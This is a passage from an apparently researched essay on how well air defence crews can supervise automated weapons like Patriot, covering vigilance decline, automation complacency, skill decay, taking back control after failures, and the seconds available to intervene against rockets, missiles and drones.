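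Watching also feels like hard work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments in which people rated it as more demanding than mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. In one study, reported fatigue rose by 120 percent during a 40-minute watch. In another, from 1971, stress hormone levels rose during three hours of supposedly understimulating work.

The understimulation theory has some support too. Gawron notes that stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock all reduce the decline. But a stimulant might also help someone whose attention is worn out, so this evidence doesn't separate the theories well. Better evidence comes from the 1960s, when Jack Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with 6 to 36 places to watch. The participants' performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout.

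*Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments that the U.S. Army's air defence researchers ran at Fort Bliss in 1961 and 1962 with about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a circle of 20 red lamps. The lamps lit in turn, completing 12 circuits a minute, and the trainee pressed a button when one failed to light, which happened between 6 and 24 times an hour.

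Several results are hard to explain with either theory. Adding false signals, either lights or tones, gave 60 trainees more to do, but they detected no more real signals than 20 others who had no extra task. The false signals were easy to tell from real ones, so this doesn't show whether planting realistic errors would work. Bergum and Lehr then told 20 trainees that their watch would last 135 minutes and let them keep their timepieces. Their detections rose by 18 percent between the fourth period and the last, while a group that did not know the length did not improve in this way. If their attention had simply run out, they should not have recovered without a rest.

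Trainees who could earn 20 cents for each signal they detected did better than unpaid trainees for only the first 20 minutes. In a later session without pay, they did worse than those who had never been paid. Occasional visits from a lieutenant colonel or master sergeant, who pointed out missed signals, raised detections throughout the watch, but detections still declined over time. Bergum and Lehr thought motivation explained most of these results.

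They also failed to reproduce Mackworth's success with feedback. Sixty trainees received complete, partial or no information about their performance, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most other researchers have found a benefit, so feedback probably helps in some tasks, but an army should not rely on it.

Short rests had a clearer effect, keeping detection almost constant over three half-hour periods. Pairing trainees who could tell each other about signals also had a clearer effect when Bergum and Lehr scored each pair as a unit. When trainees shared a booth but could not discuss signals, their detection declined much as it did for trainees working alone. A second person therefore helped mainly by providing another chance to catch the signal. In two experiments, partners' scores were strongly correlated (0.71 and 0.77), so some pairs contained two poor watchers. This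 would limit the protection a Patriot crew gets from having two people at the consoles. Later research on pairs has been inconsistent, and in one experiment teams did worse than people working alone.

Another explanation for the decline is expectation. Short practice sessions usually contain many signals, so people start by expecting too many and then report fewer to match what they see. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this. It explains growing caution better than it explains lapses. Klein and Feltmate agree with the psychologist Donald Broadbent that no single theory will account for everything, which seems right given how many things affect performance.

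An air defence crew also has to deal with sudden changes of pace. In 1975, Krulewitz and colleagues moved people from a slow stream of events to a fast one during a watch. Those people detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast pace from the start. But in a 1990 experiment by Gluckman, people who went from one monitoring task to two did as well as those who had handled both throughout. A raid brings faster events and extra tasks together, and neither experiment shows how a crew would cope with both.

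### Watching a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants had to find every signal themselves, whereas a Patriot operator has to catch a computer's mistakes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this problem in 1993 by having volunteers supervise an automated monitoring task while they did other work by hand. The volunteers caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability changed from one period to the next than when it stayed constant. Constant reliability had encouraged them to stop checking. This complacency appeared only when people had other tasks competing for their attention.

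That condition matters for weapons crews. On a quiet night an operator has time to check the computer, though he may be bored. During a raid he must attend to the radio, the queue and the rules of engagement, and he is more likely to rely on the computer's labels.

The type of help a computer gives also matters. In a 1990 experiment, Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage targets in a simulated air defence task. The computer gave some of them information about a target's status and gave others a recommended identification. When the computer was wrong, performance suffered more among those given recommendations.

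Rovira and colleagues extended this in 2007 with a simulated ground battle, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007). Participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. The computer gave them one of four kinds of help:

- plain information about the possible pairings, such as distances, with no ranking
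- a ranked list of every pairing
- the three best pairings
- the single best pairing

When the advice was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than plain information did and significantly sped up decisions. When it was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation but not with plain information. The harm was greater when the computer was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. People had apparently learned to trust the more accurate computer, so its mistakes misled them more.

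Patriot's queue resembles the ranked list in this experiment, so the result is worrying for semi-automatic mode. However, an aid that is wrong one time in five is much less reliable than any army would want in a missile defence system. The experiment suggests that better reliability makes the remaining errors harder to catch, but it tested only two levels of reliability, so it cannot show how far the trend continues.

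Parasuraman and colleagues recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but only a moderate level for making decisions unless the automation is perfectly reliable. They also favour adaptive automation, which adjusts how much help it gives according to mission events or the operator's state. This resembles the flexible automation that Hawley had hoped for in 1994. They report that it improved performance and situation awareness and evened out the workload in simulated reconnaissance missions with several uncrewed vehicles. However, better overall performance does not necessarily mean that operators caught more of the machine's errors.

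Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. An operator who trusts the machine too little can therefore also do badly, particularly when time is short.

### One wrong label in a thousand

Even a careful operator will rarely be right when he challenges a very reliable machine. Suppose a weapon classifies 1,000 tracks and gets one wrong. The operator challenges 90 percent of wrong classifications and 5 percent of correct ones. On average he makes 0.9 correct challenges and about 50 mistaken ones, so fewer than 2 percent of his challenges are right.

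Greater alertness barely changes the share of the operator's challenges that are right. If he caught every wrong label, that share would still be about 2 percent. If he kept his 90 percent catch rate but questioned only one correct label in 1,000, it would be nearly half. To question so few correct labels, he needs evidence the computer lacks, such as a radio report.

There is about a 40% chance that an operator's first 50 challenges will all be mistaken. Each one takes time and may irritate the officer who has to deal with it. Feedback helped Mackworth's participants, but here it may teach the operator not to make challenges.

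Craig's research on expectation suggests that the operator could cut his challenges to one per 1,000 tracks, matching the number of wrong labels. He would then catch only about 38 percent of the errors. This assumes the standard bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory and no change in his sensitivity. His judgement would look much better, because 38 percent of his challenges would now be right, but he would miss six times as many errors as before.

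A second opinion can help. Suppose someone with separate evidence and the same error rates reviews every challenge, and the crew acts only if the reviewer agrees. The crew will then catch 81 percent of the errors, and about a quarter of the confirmed challenges will be right.

| How the crew challenges | Wrong labels caught | Mistaken challenges per 1,000 tracks | Share of challenges that are right |
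|---|---|---|---|
| Operator challenges readily | 90% | 50 | Under 2% |
| Operator challenges only as often as errors occur | 38% | 0.6 | 38% |
| Operator challenges readily and a second person must agree | 81% | 2.5 | About 24% |

The last row depends on the second person having different information, and a battalion looking at the same false track would not have it. Even with good information, the review takes time that the crew may not have.

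How readily an operator should challenge depends on the stakes. His original behaviour corresponds to a β of about 1.7, which by Gawron's formula is the best policy only if a missed error matters nearly 600 times as much as a mistaken challenge. This could be true on a quiet day with airliners overhead, when holding fire for a minute would do little harm. It is much less likely during a missile attack, when a minute's delay could let a warhead through. A crew that learned one habit in peacetime would have to change it quickly at the start of a war.

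### Laboratory watches and real ones

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the problem, because the participants are usually beginners with nothing at stake, looking for a faint or brief signal that they have barely practised finding. Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies in *Predicting Human Performance III*. He thought researchers gave people much too little practice, and he concluded that none of the available studies fully met his standards. The decline he found for stationary signals was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving displays produced a larger decline, which he attributed partly to tired eyes.

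Practice seems to help. Gawron reports that newly trained operators decline much more than experienced ones. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline. That kind of practice suits a target that always looks the same, but a mislabelled aircraft may look different each time.

Clear signals also help. At Fort Bliss, trainees noticed 94.9 percent of the large needle movements on a meter, compared with 82.2 percent of the lamp failures. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. A track stays on a Patriot screen, so an operator who looked away for five seconds would probably find a new one when he looked back, though he would have less time to deal with it. He would have missed Mackworth's skip, which was over in a moment.

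There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, but it does show a real problem. The wartime observers were missing submarines before anyone built a clock test. About half of the 30 or so applications that Swets reviewed in 1977 came from industry, and he still concluded that people grow stricter over time. In 1989, Johnson and McMenemy had soldiers stand in a foxhole for three hours of simulated sentry duty, watching a realistic scene for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The soldiers took longer to detect the targets as the watch went on, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less. Though simulated, this was much closer to military service than a student watching a clock.

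Laboratory tests may also make watchkeepers look better than they are. Participants know that signals will come, usually several times an hour, and people detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer. Participants are normally rested, too. In a simulated radar task from 1973, detections fell from 100 to 70 percent as the time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. A real crew may be tired, on watch for much longer than two hours, and waiting for an event that none of its members has ever seen.

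Researchers cannot easily reproduce such a watch. Signal detection theory works best when people make many errors, so experimenters have weakened the signals or asked for a confidence rating after every event. Klein and Feltmate point out that these changes improve the measurements but make the task less like real watchkeeping. An experiment with one signal a month would be realistic but take years to produce a usable detection rate.

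### How well the half-hour limit holds up

Most of the decline in Mackworth's participants had happened by about Bainbridge's half-hour mark. Later research found that at least half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, and that it can begin within the first few in very demanding tasks, so people do not watch well for the whole half-hour. Even after 30 minutes, many participants went on catching more than half of the signals for another hour or more, and some hardly declined when they had clear signals, long practice or short rests.

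Her limit therefore exaggerates the difficulty of noticing a new track on an empty screen. A rested operator can probably do that well beyond half an hour, especially if the console also makes a sound. A wrong label is much harder to notice because it looks like a correct one and sets off no alarm. To catch it, the operator has to doubt a machine that has nearly always been right, when most of his earlier doubts were mistaken. He could easily miss the error in the first minute of his watch.

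## Experiments on skill loss and on taking back control

An operator who doubts a label still has to work out what the object is and act on the answer. He may have forgotten which switches to press, or how to tell a real missile from a false track. He may also remember both but not know what is happening in the sky. Hand skill and diagnostic skill fade over months without practice, while his knowledge of the current situation can be out of date within minutes, because a jet flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute.

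These losses need different remedies. Practice restores a skill, but an officer who has just looked up from his paperwork needs a briefing, a clear display or some time to grasp the current situation. Researchers have usually studied skill loss by retesting people after a gap in practice, and loss of awareness of the situation by making a machine fail while someone supervises it.

### How fast unused skills fade

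The best-known review of skill decay, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), collected 189 results from 53 articles in which researchers tested people after training and again after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) tabulates 178 of these results. Skill loss is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's scores differ. Someone of average ability who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

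| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 1 year | 3 | −1.27 |

Elsewhere in the dissertation, Tatel quotes the 1998 review's figures slightly differently, as −0.01 for a gap of less than a day and −1.40 for a gap of more than a year. The loss over a long gap is large in both versions.

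Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, but the average losses do not rise steadily. People tested within a week had apparently lost more than people tested after one to three months. Skills don't recover by themselves, so the likely reason is that each average comes from different studies of different tasks. Half of the results involved gaps in practice of a week or less, and only three involved more than a year. The review is good evidence that unused skills fade, but it gives little basis for estimating how much a crew would lose in, say, four months.

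The loss also varied with the type of task and how it was scored. It averaged 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. When researchers scored accuracy, the average was 1.02, and when they scored speed, it was 0.33. Judging whether a track is an aircraft or a missile is a mental task in which accuracy matters, so these averages are discouraging for weapons crews. However, the mental tasks in the review included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with reading a radar display.

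Reviews disagree about whether people retain fixed procedures, such as a sequence of switch actions, better than continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained procedures better, but they suspected that this result was misleading because most of the continuous tasks in their review were also mental ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, found that people retained continuous tasks better.

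Tatel then assembled a much larger collection, 1,352 results from 457 sources, and limited it to skills that involve movement. The loss of accuracy grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and the loss of speed by about 0.06. The model predicts a total loss in accuracy of 0.72 after six months and 1.18 after a year. In a published version of this analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), Tatel and Ackerman estimated that people lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. An operator who has not practised might therefore stay quick for longer than he stays accurate, and in semi-automatic mode he could quickly approve the wrong target.

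These estimates fit console work better than judgement about tracks, because Tatel left out purely mental tasks. They also average very different skills. The length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation in the accuracy results, and people forgot real-world tasks more slowly than artificial laboratory ones. Accuracy also declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to use the skill, which most crews on duty would have.

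### Soldiers and fighter pilots after a gap

Tatel cites one study, from 1999, of a task similar to a missile crew's. Henik and colleagues reported that soldiers' knowledge of how to operate a tank's gun position or missile launcher declined without practice, and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it.

Military medicine provides a newer example of a skill that people rarely use but may need immediately. *Retention of en route cricothyroidotomy skills* tested novices on opening an emergency airway through the front of the neck. Their skill declined significantly after they had mastered it. Of those who had a brief refresher several months before a test at 24 months, 60 percent met the time and checklist standards. The researchers recommended refreshing the skill at least every six months. Unlike a medic following the known steps of this procedure, an operator facing a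 doubtful track must first decide whether anything is wrong.

The most reassuring military result comes from F-16 pilots. In *Examining Operational Skill Decay* (2011), Holt, Schreiber and colleagues trained teams of four in linked simulators for five days, then retested them after three or six months of normal duty. Complete data came from 18 teams, or 72 pilots. No mission outcome got significantly worse, including the number of enemy attackers stopped and F-16s lost.

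On five measures of how well pilots managed their distance from the enemy, the three-month teams got worse and the six-month teams improved, even though a longer gap should cause more forgetting. Holt and colleagues strongly suspected that some skills had declined without their detecting it. The sample was small, the pilots were experienced, and many of them had kept practising during the gap. If each team counts as one observation, a study of 18 teams would reliably detect a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one.

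The study shows that months of ordinary duty need not cause an obvious collapse in performance. But an F-16 pilot's ordinary duty includes flying and practice fights, while a Patriot operator can spend the same months watching an empty screen, which gives much less practice.

### Hand flying and thinking in airline pilots

Airline pilots are a better test of automation itself, because they keep working while a machine does much of what they once did by hand. An earlier experiment suggested which of their skills would suffer. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still control the aircraft surprisingly well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

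Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether years of supervising automation had a similar effect. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different aids. Only two said they practised at least sometimes without the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer. The group still flew reasonably well by hand. Few strayed far from the approach path, and those who did noticed quickly and abandoned the landing.

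The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to use radio beacons without the flight computer and its map, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that it is "flat-out intellectual work" to build and update a mental picture of the flight.

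The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but they found it harder to act on that suspicion. When the altimeter gave false readings, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with another instrument. All five who made no comparison drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who made one. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight triggered it at least four times.

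For a weapons crew, tuning the beacon is like calling up a track's height and speed, and working out the aircraft's position is like deciding whether those numbers fit a missile. The experiment suggests that an operator could still work the console well but misread what it shows. It also suggests that noticing a fault is only a small part of taking back control.

Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with pilots who had never used it, so they measured present weaknesses and could only infer that skills had declined. They did find that mind-wandering was a possible reason. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that people keep their mental skills if they closely follow what the automation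 is doing. But weaker pilots may be more easily distracted. Also, with only 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

Other researchers have found more trouble with hand flying. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen described 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and fell below the standard for an airline licence. For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues chose 57 Airbus pilots largely at random, because pilots who volunteer for such experiments tend to be fairly skilled. Each had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many total flying hours, but had averaged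 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

The captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so recent practice was not the only difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann partly addressed this in *Flying the Needles* (2016) by testing 126 captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted performance best. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total experience or the time since flight school.

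This does not necessarily contradict Casner and colleagues, who mostly counted large errors. The Haslbeck studies measured small, continuous deviations from the ideal path, which would reveal rustiness sooner. They did not test navigation or diagnosis, so they cannot show whether hand flying suffers more than thinking. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings because their flights are longer, so automation is only part of the reason they lack practice.

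The airline studies support keeping crews in recent practice, and Casner's results suggest practising judgement as well as switch actions. The encouraging results on hand skills may not apply to Patriot crews, because those results depend on people having first learned the skills thoroughly, which recruits trained mainly on an automated weapon may not have done. A drone pilot who must land a large aircraft by hand is more like the people in these experiments.

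### Resuming a task in progress

People can struggle to take over from a machine even when they have practised recently. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions, to help with a navigation task. When the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. How much control they had kept while the program was working made a large difference.

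The delay appeared within one laboratory experiment, so skill decay cannot easily explain it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People who work out a route themselves must compare the alternatives, which they can ignore as long as a system recommends one. Similarly, a Patriot operator may know how the software labeled a track but not how close it came to choosing a different label.

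A delay of a few seconds endangered no one in a navigation experiment, but at a weapons console it could use up much of the time a crew has to veto an engagement. The experiment also made the failure obvious, whereas a wrong label on a Patriot track sets off no alarm.

Endsley and Kaber then compared a wider range of arrangements in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They varied how a person and a computer divided the work of monitoring the display, proposing options, choosing one and carrying it out. People recovered better from failures when they had taken some part in carrying out the task. This offers a little support for semi-automatic mode, which Hawley dismissed as little better than making rote log entries. But pressing a switch to approve the computer's target may involve an operator much less than the manual actions in the experiment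 did.

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on people working with automation. They report that multitasking delays a person's return to control, and that people may also take longer when they feel no time pressure. A raid makes the urgency clear but also brings radio calls and more tracks to judge, so it is hard to predict whether a crew would take back control faster or slower than a laboratory volunteer.

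### The trade-off between routine work and failure

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as machines take over more of a task. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, from those that only gather information to those that also analyse it, choose an action and carry it out.

Routine performance clearly improved as the degree of automation rose, and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, people who had worked with more of it performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. A machine that chooses the action saves its operator effort, but some of that effort would have kept him informed. When he has to take over, he knows less about the situation and has more of the task to do.

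The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. Rovira's ground-battle experiment fits this pattern, since wrong recommendations did much more damage than plain information. Patriot selects actions in both its automatic and semi-automatic modes, so switching to semi-automatic would not make the crew do the selection they may later need to take over.

Not everyone accepts that the trade-off is general. In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues studied people managing faults in a simulated spacecraft. Those with the most automated assistant coped comparatively well when it broke down, apparently because they had used their spare time to keep checking the system. Spare attention can therefore help an operator cope when automation fails, if he uses it to monitor the right information.

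In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off among professional nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and reported that they did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. Professional training might protect people in ways that laboratory experiments miss, but showing this would require a failure that forced the operators to do the automated work themselves.

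A Patriot crew has more training than most laboratory volunteers and much less time to respond than most nuclear operators, so neither group is a close match. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect that crews will be worse at taking over from a machine that selects their targets, but it can't show how much worse.

### Evidence from AI aids

Until recently, almost all the evidence on losing skill to automation came from aviation and the laboratory. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors performing colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

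The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth. If lost skill caused the whole drop, experienced doctors had become noticeably worse at finding these growths within months.

The study was observational, so it cannot establish that cause. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the doctors' effort, the mix of patients or other conditions may have changed at the same time. A doctor used to a highlighted box might also search less carefully when it is missing, and a reminder might correct that habit much faster than retraining could restore a lost skill. Testing the same doctors repeatedly on the same kinds of recorded examination, with their effort and workload controlled,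 would help separate these explanations.

Like air defence, the work involves finding something important on a screen that usually shows nothing of interest. But a doctor without the aid still sees the bowel itself, while a Patriot operator in manual operation sees tracks that the computer has created, so he depends on the machine even after taking over part of its job. He also has less time than the doctor and much less practice with real targets.

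Work from 2026 has not settled whether AI causes lasting skill loss. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI help affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the AI. The experiment was about learning a skill rather than losing one, but learning may be the more relevant problem for recruits who start on an automated weapon, because they never learned the manual skill. Gan and Gan conclude that no existing study isolates the full chain from less practice to poorer independent checking later.

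Their own contribution is a mathematical model of an organisation that pays for human skill as a backup to an automatic checker. While the checker is working, a better checker makes extra human skill less valuable, so the organisation may cut back on practice. In one example, people and a very informative checker together catch 99.3 percent of errors, but the people catch only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75 percent. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of people's skill.

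The model does show a risk that experiments on individuals miss. Even if an army knows exactly how quickly its crews forget, it may decide that practice is not worth the cost while the weapon performs well. If it resumes practice only after a failure, that may be too late. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10 percent of their capability each period, so the organisation must begin with about 37 percent more capability than it needs. However, the model assumes that people know when the checker has failed, and a crew looking at a convincing false missile would not know this.

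### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have kept some of a group of trained air defence crews in automatic mode for months and then tested how well they operate manually. Existing studies each cover part of this design. Casner and colleagues tested professionals after years of automation but had no earlier scores for them. Holt and colleagues had earlier scores, but their pilots had not spent the time between tests supervising an automated weapon. Endsley and Kiris made automation fail during a task but did not measure forgetting over months.

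A useful trial would randomly assign comparable crews to six months of simulator sessions, either mainly in automatic mode or mainly making identification and engagement decisions themselves. Both groups would need the same number of hours and targets, so that only the amount of automation differed. Researchers would test every crew before and after on unfamiliar scenarios, including false missiles, friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and real threats that the software had labelled correctly. They would need to count the correct labels a crew challenged as well as the wrong ones it missed, since a crew could catch every wrong label by rejecting everything.

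The final test should also distinguish crews that have lost skill from crews that have lost track of the situation. Half of the crews in each group could take over suddenly, and the other half could first run the same air battle themselves for 20 minutes. If the crews from automatic mode did badly only when they took over suddenly, they would mainly need better displays and handovers. If they still did badly after 20 minutes in control, they would probably need more practice at making the decisions themselves.

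If six months in automatic mode lowered crews' average score by 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other group, a simple comparison in such a trial would need about 32 crews in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a difference half that size, it would need about 128 in each group. Using each crew's earlier score as a baseline would reduce these numbers, but an army would probably still have to draw crews from several battalions.

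## Time calculations: can a crew intervene before a missile or rocket arrives?

Twenty minutes at the controls might restore a crew's grasp of an air battle, but a ballistic missile can arrive in two. Even an alert and skilled crew can step in only if the engagement leaves someone time to notice a problem, judge it and act. A subtraction gives the most time they can have:

time for people = threat's travel time − tracking time − interceptor's flight time

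Travel time runs from when the radar first detects the threat to when the interceptor must hit it. Tracking time is how long the radar and computer need to work out the threat's speed and course. Messages and launcher delays also use some of the remaining time, so people get somewhat less than the formula gives.

### Rockets, sea-skimming missiles and drones

A rocket fired at 45 degrees, with no air resistance, stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance to the target in metres and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A rocket takes about 29 seconds to arrive from 4 km away, 45 seconds from 10 km and 90 seconds from 40 km, so ten times the distance gives the defenders only about three times as long.

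Real rockets meet air resistance and burn fuel on the way up, so their flight times differ from these. The attacker can also shorten the flight by firing at a lower angle. In the same simplified model, a rocket fired from 10 km away at 30 degrees lands after 34 seconds instead of 45 seconds.

Suppose the defenders need 10 seconds from launch to detect the rocket and predict where it will land. Suppose also that the interceptor flies for 10 seconds and must hit at least 5 seconds before the rocket would land. People then have about 4 seconds to intervene against the rocket from 4 km, 20 seconds for the one from 10 km and 65 seconds for the one from 40 km.

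A missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A radar can first detect it at roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying 5 metres above it from about 27.6 km away. Suppose the ship must hit the missile 5 km away, after 10 seconds of tracking and 6 seconds of interceptor flight. The crew then has about 59 seconds to intervene if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and 9 seconds if it flies at 900 metres per second.

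Tripling the missile's speed cuts the crew's time to less than a sixth, because tracking and interception still take 16 seconds. At about 1,400 metres per second, the crew has no time left. Raising the radar to 30 metres would give the crew almost 5 more seconds against the 900-metre-per-second missile, increasing their time by about half. A crew can also detect a missile later than the geometry allows. *TWZ's How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a cruiser that reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing on two friendly jets.

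A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 km. If twenty appear together and one officer judges them in turn, he has 10 seconds for each, less the time needed for tracking and interception. If they arrive a minute apart, he has about a minute for each.

To compare these cases, also assume that an operator needs 3 seconds to notice a track, 5 to read its height and speed, and 2 to press a switch, and that asking another post about the track adds 20 seconds.

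| Illustration | Seconds left for people | Operator's own check (10 seconds) | Check plus a radio call (30 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket from 4 km | 4 | No | No |
| Rocket from 10 km | 20 | Yes | No |
| Rocket from 40 km | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s | 9 | No | No |
| One drone | 200, before deductions | Yes | Yes |
| Each of twenty drones, judged in turn | 10, before deductions | Barely | No |

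When the crew has less time, the radio call is the first step it has to drop. This is a serious loss because the call can give the crew information the computer lacks.

### How long people take

Few published measurements could replace the assumed 10 and 30 seconds. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in the Naval Postgraduate School study *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, found a general lack of open data on how long air defence decisions take and left the timing of human decisions to future research.

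Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a *60 Minutes* interview with Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason. He could see an incoming ballistic missile one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, which is between 8 and 25 percent of the time the missile was in view.

An Iron Dome officer identified as Lieutenant O described an even shorter time in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams*, saying that in some incidents he had three to five seconds to consider everything and fire. Such figures are estimates of the time available, and nobody has shown that it is enough for a sound check. An officer can easily approve a computer's recommendation in four seconds, but finding out that it is wrong may take much longer. In the out-of-the-loop experiments, people who had been relying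 on automation took longer to decide once it failed.

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets within about a minute. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the Navy investigation described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The first missile destroyed its target and the second narrowly missed.

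An effective order within the first minute might have prevented the second launch. Even a slower order could have been useful, because the ship had also targeted a third jet, though it did not fire at it. Five minutes on one confused night is not a typical reaction time. Published cases probably make crews look slower than they usually are, because crews that stop a mistaken engagement quickly are less likely to be investigated at length.

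### Models of the decision chain

Jones and colleagues modelled the whole process as 17 decisions, from collecting sensor data to authorising a second attack. They ran 1,000 simulated engagements against each of three threats, with a different amount of automation for each.

In the first case, people made every decision. An early-warning radar detected a fast Chinese drone more than 4,800 km away, 58.65 minutes before it would arrive, and people always finished deciding in time. The team had no measured decision times, so it divided the drone's flight time by 17 and gave people 3.45 minutes for each decision. Because two pairs of decisions ran in parallel in the model, the full sequence normally took about 52 minutes. The drone's arrival time varied by up to 10 percent, so it was never less than about 53 minutes. People always finished in time because of these assumptions, and the result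 provides no evidence about real crews.

At the other extreme, software made every decision against a hypersonic missile that a ship's radar detected 310 km away. The missile needed 1.51 minutes to arrive. The team again divided the flight time by 17, which gave the software about five seconds per decision. The software finished in time in 83.5 percent of the runs.

In the middle case, a missile took 9.72 minutes to arrive. The team set the level of automation for each decision according to how much harm a mistake could do, and left the riskiest decisions to people. The defence failed in all 1,000 runs because the missile struck while someone was still selecting the attack. When the team automated six decisions more heavily, the defence succeeded in every run. Those six included the two it had rated riskiest: selecting the attack and checking whether friendly forces were nearby. Time pressure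 had therefore led the team to automate more of a check that helps prevent fratricide. How much more automation the check would need in practice depends on real decision times, which the model does not include.

The model's assumptions also favor the defenders. It assumes that threats come one at a time, fly straight at constant speed, and are always detected and destroyed. It allows one second for the weapon to react and about six seconds for all delays outside the 17 decisions, so it leaves out most of the interceptor's flight.

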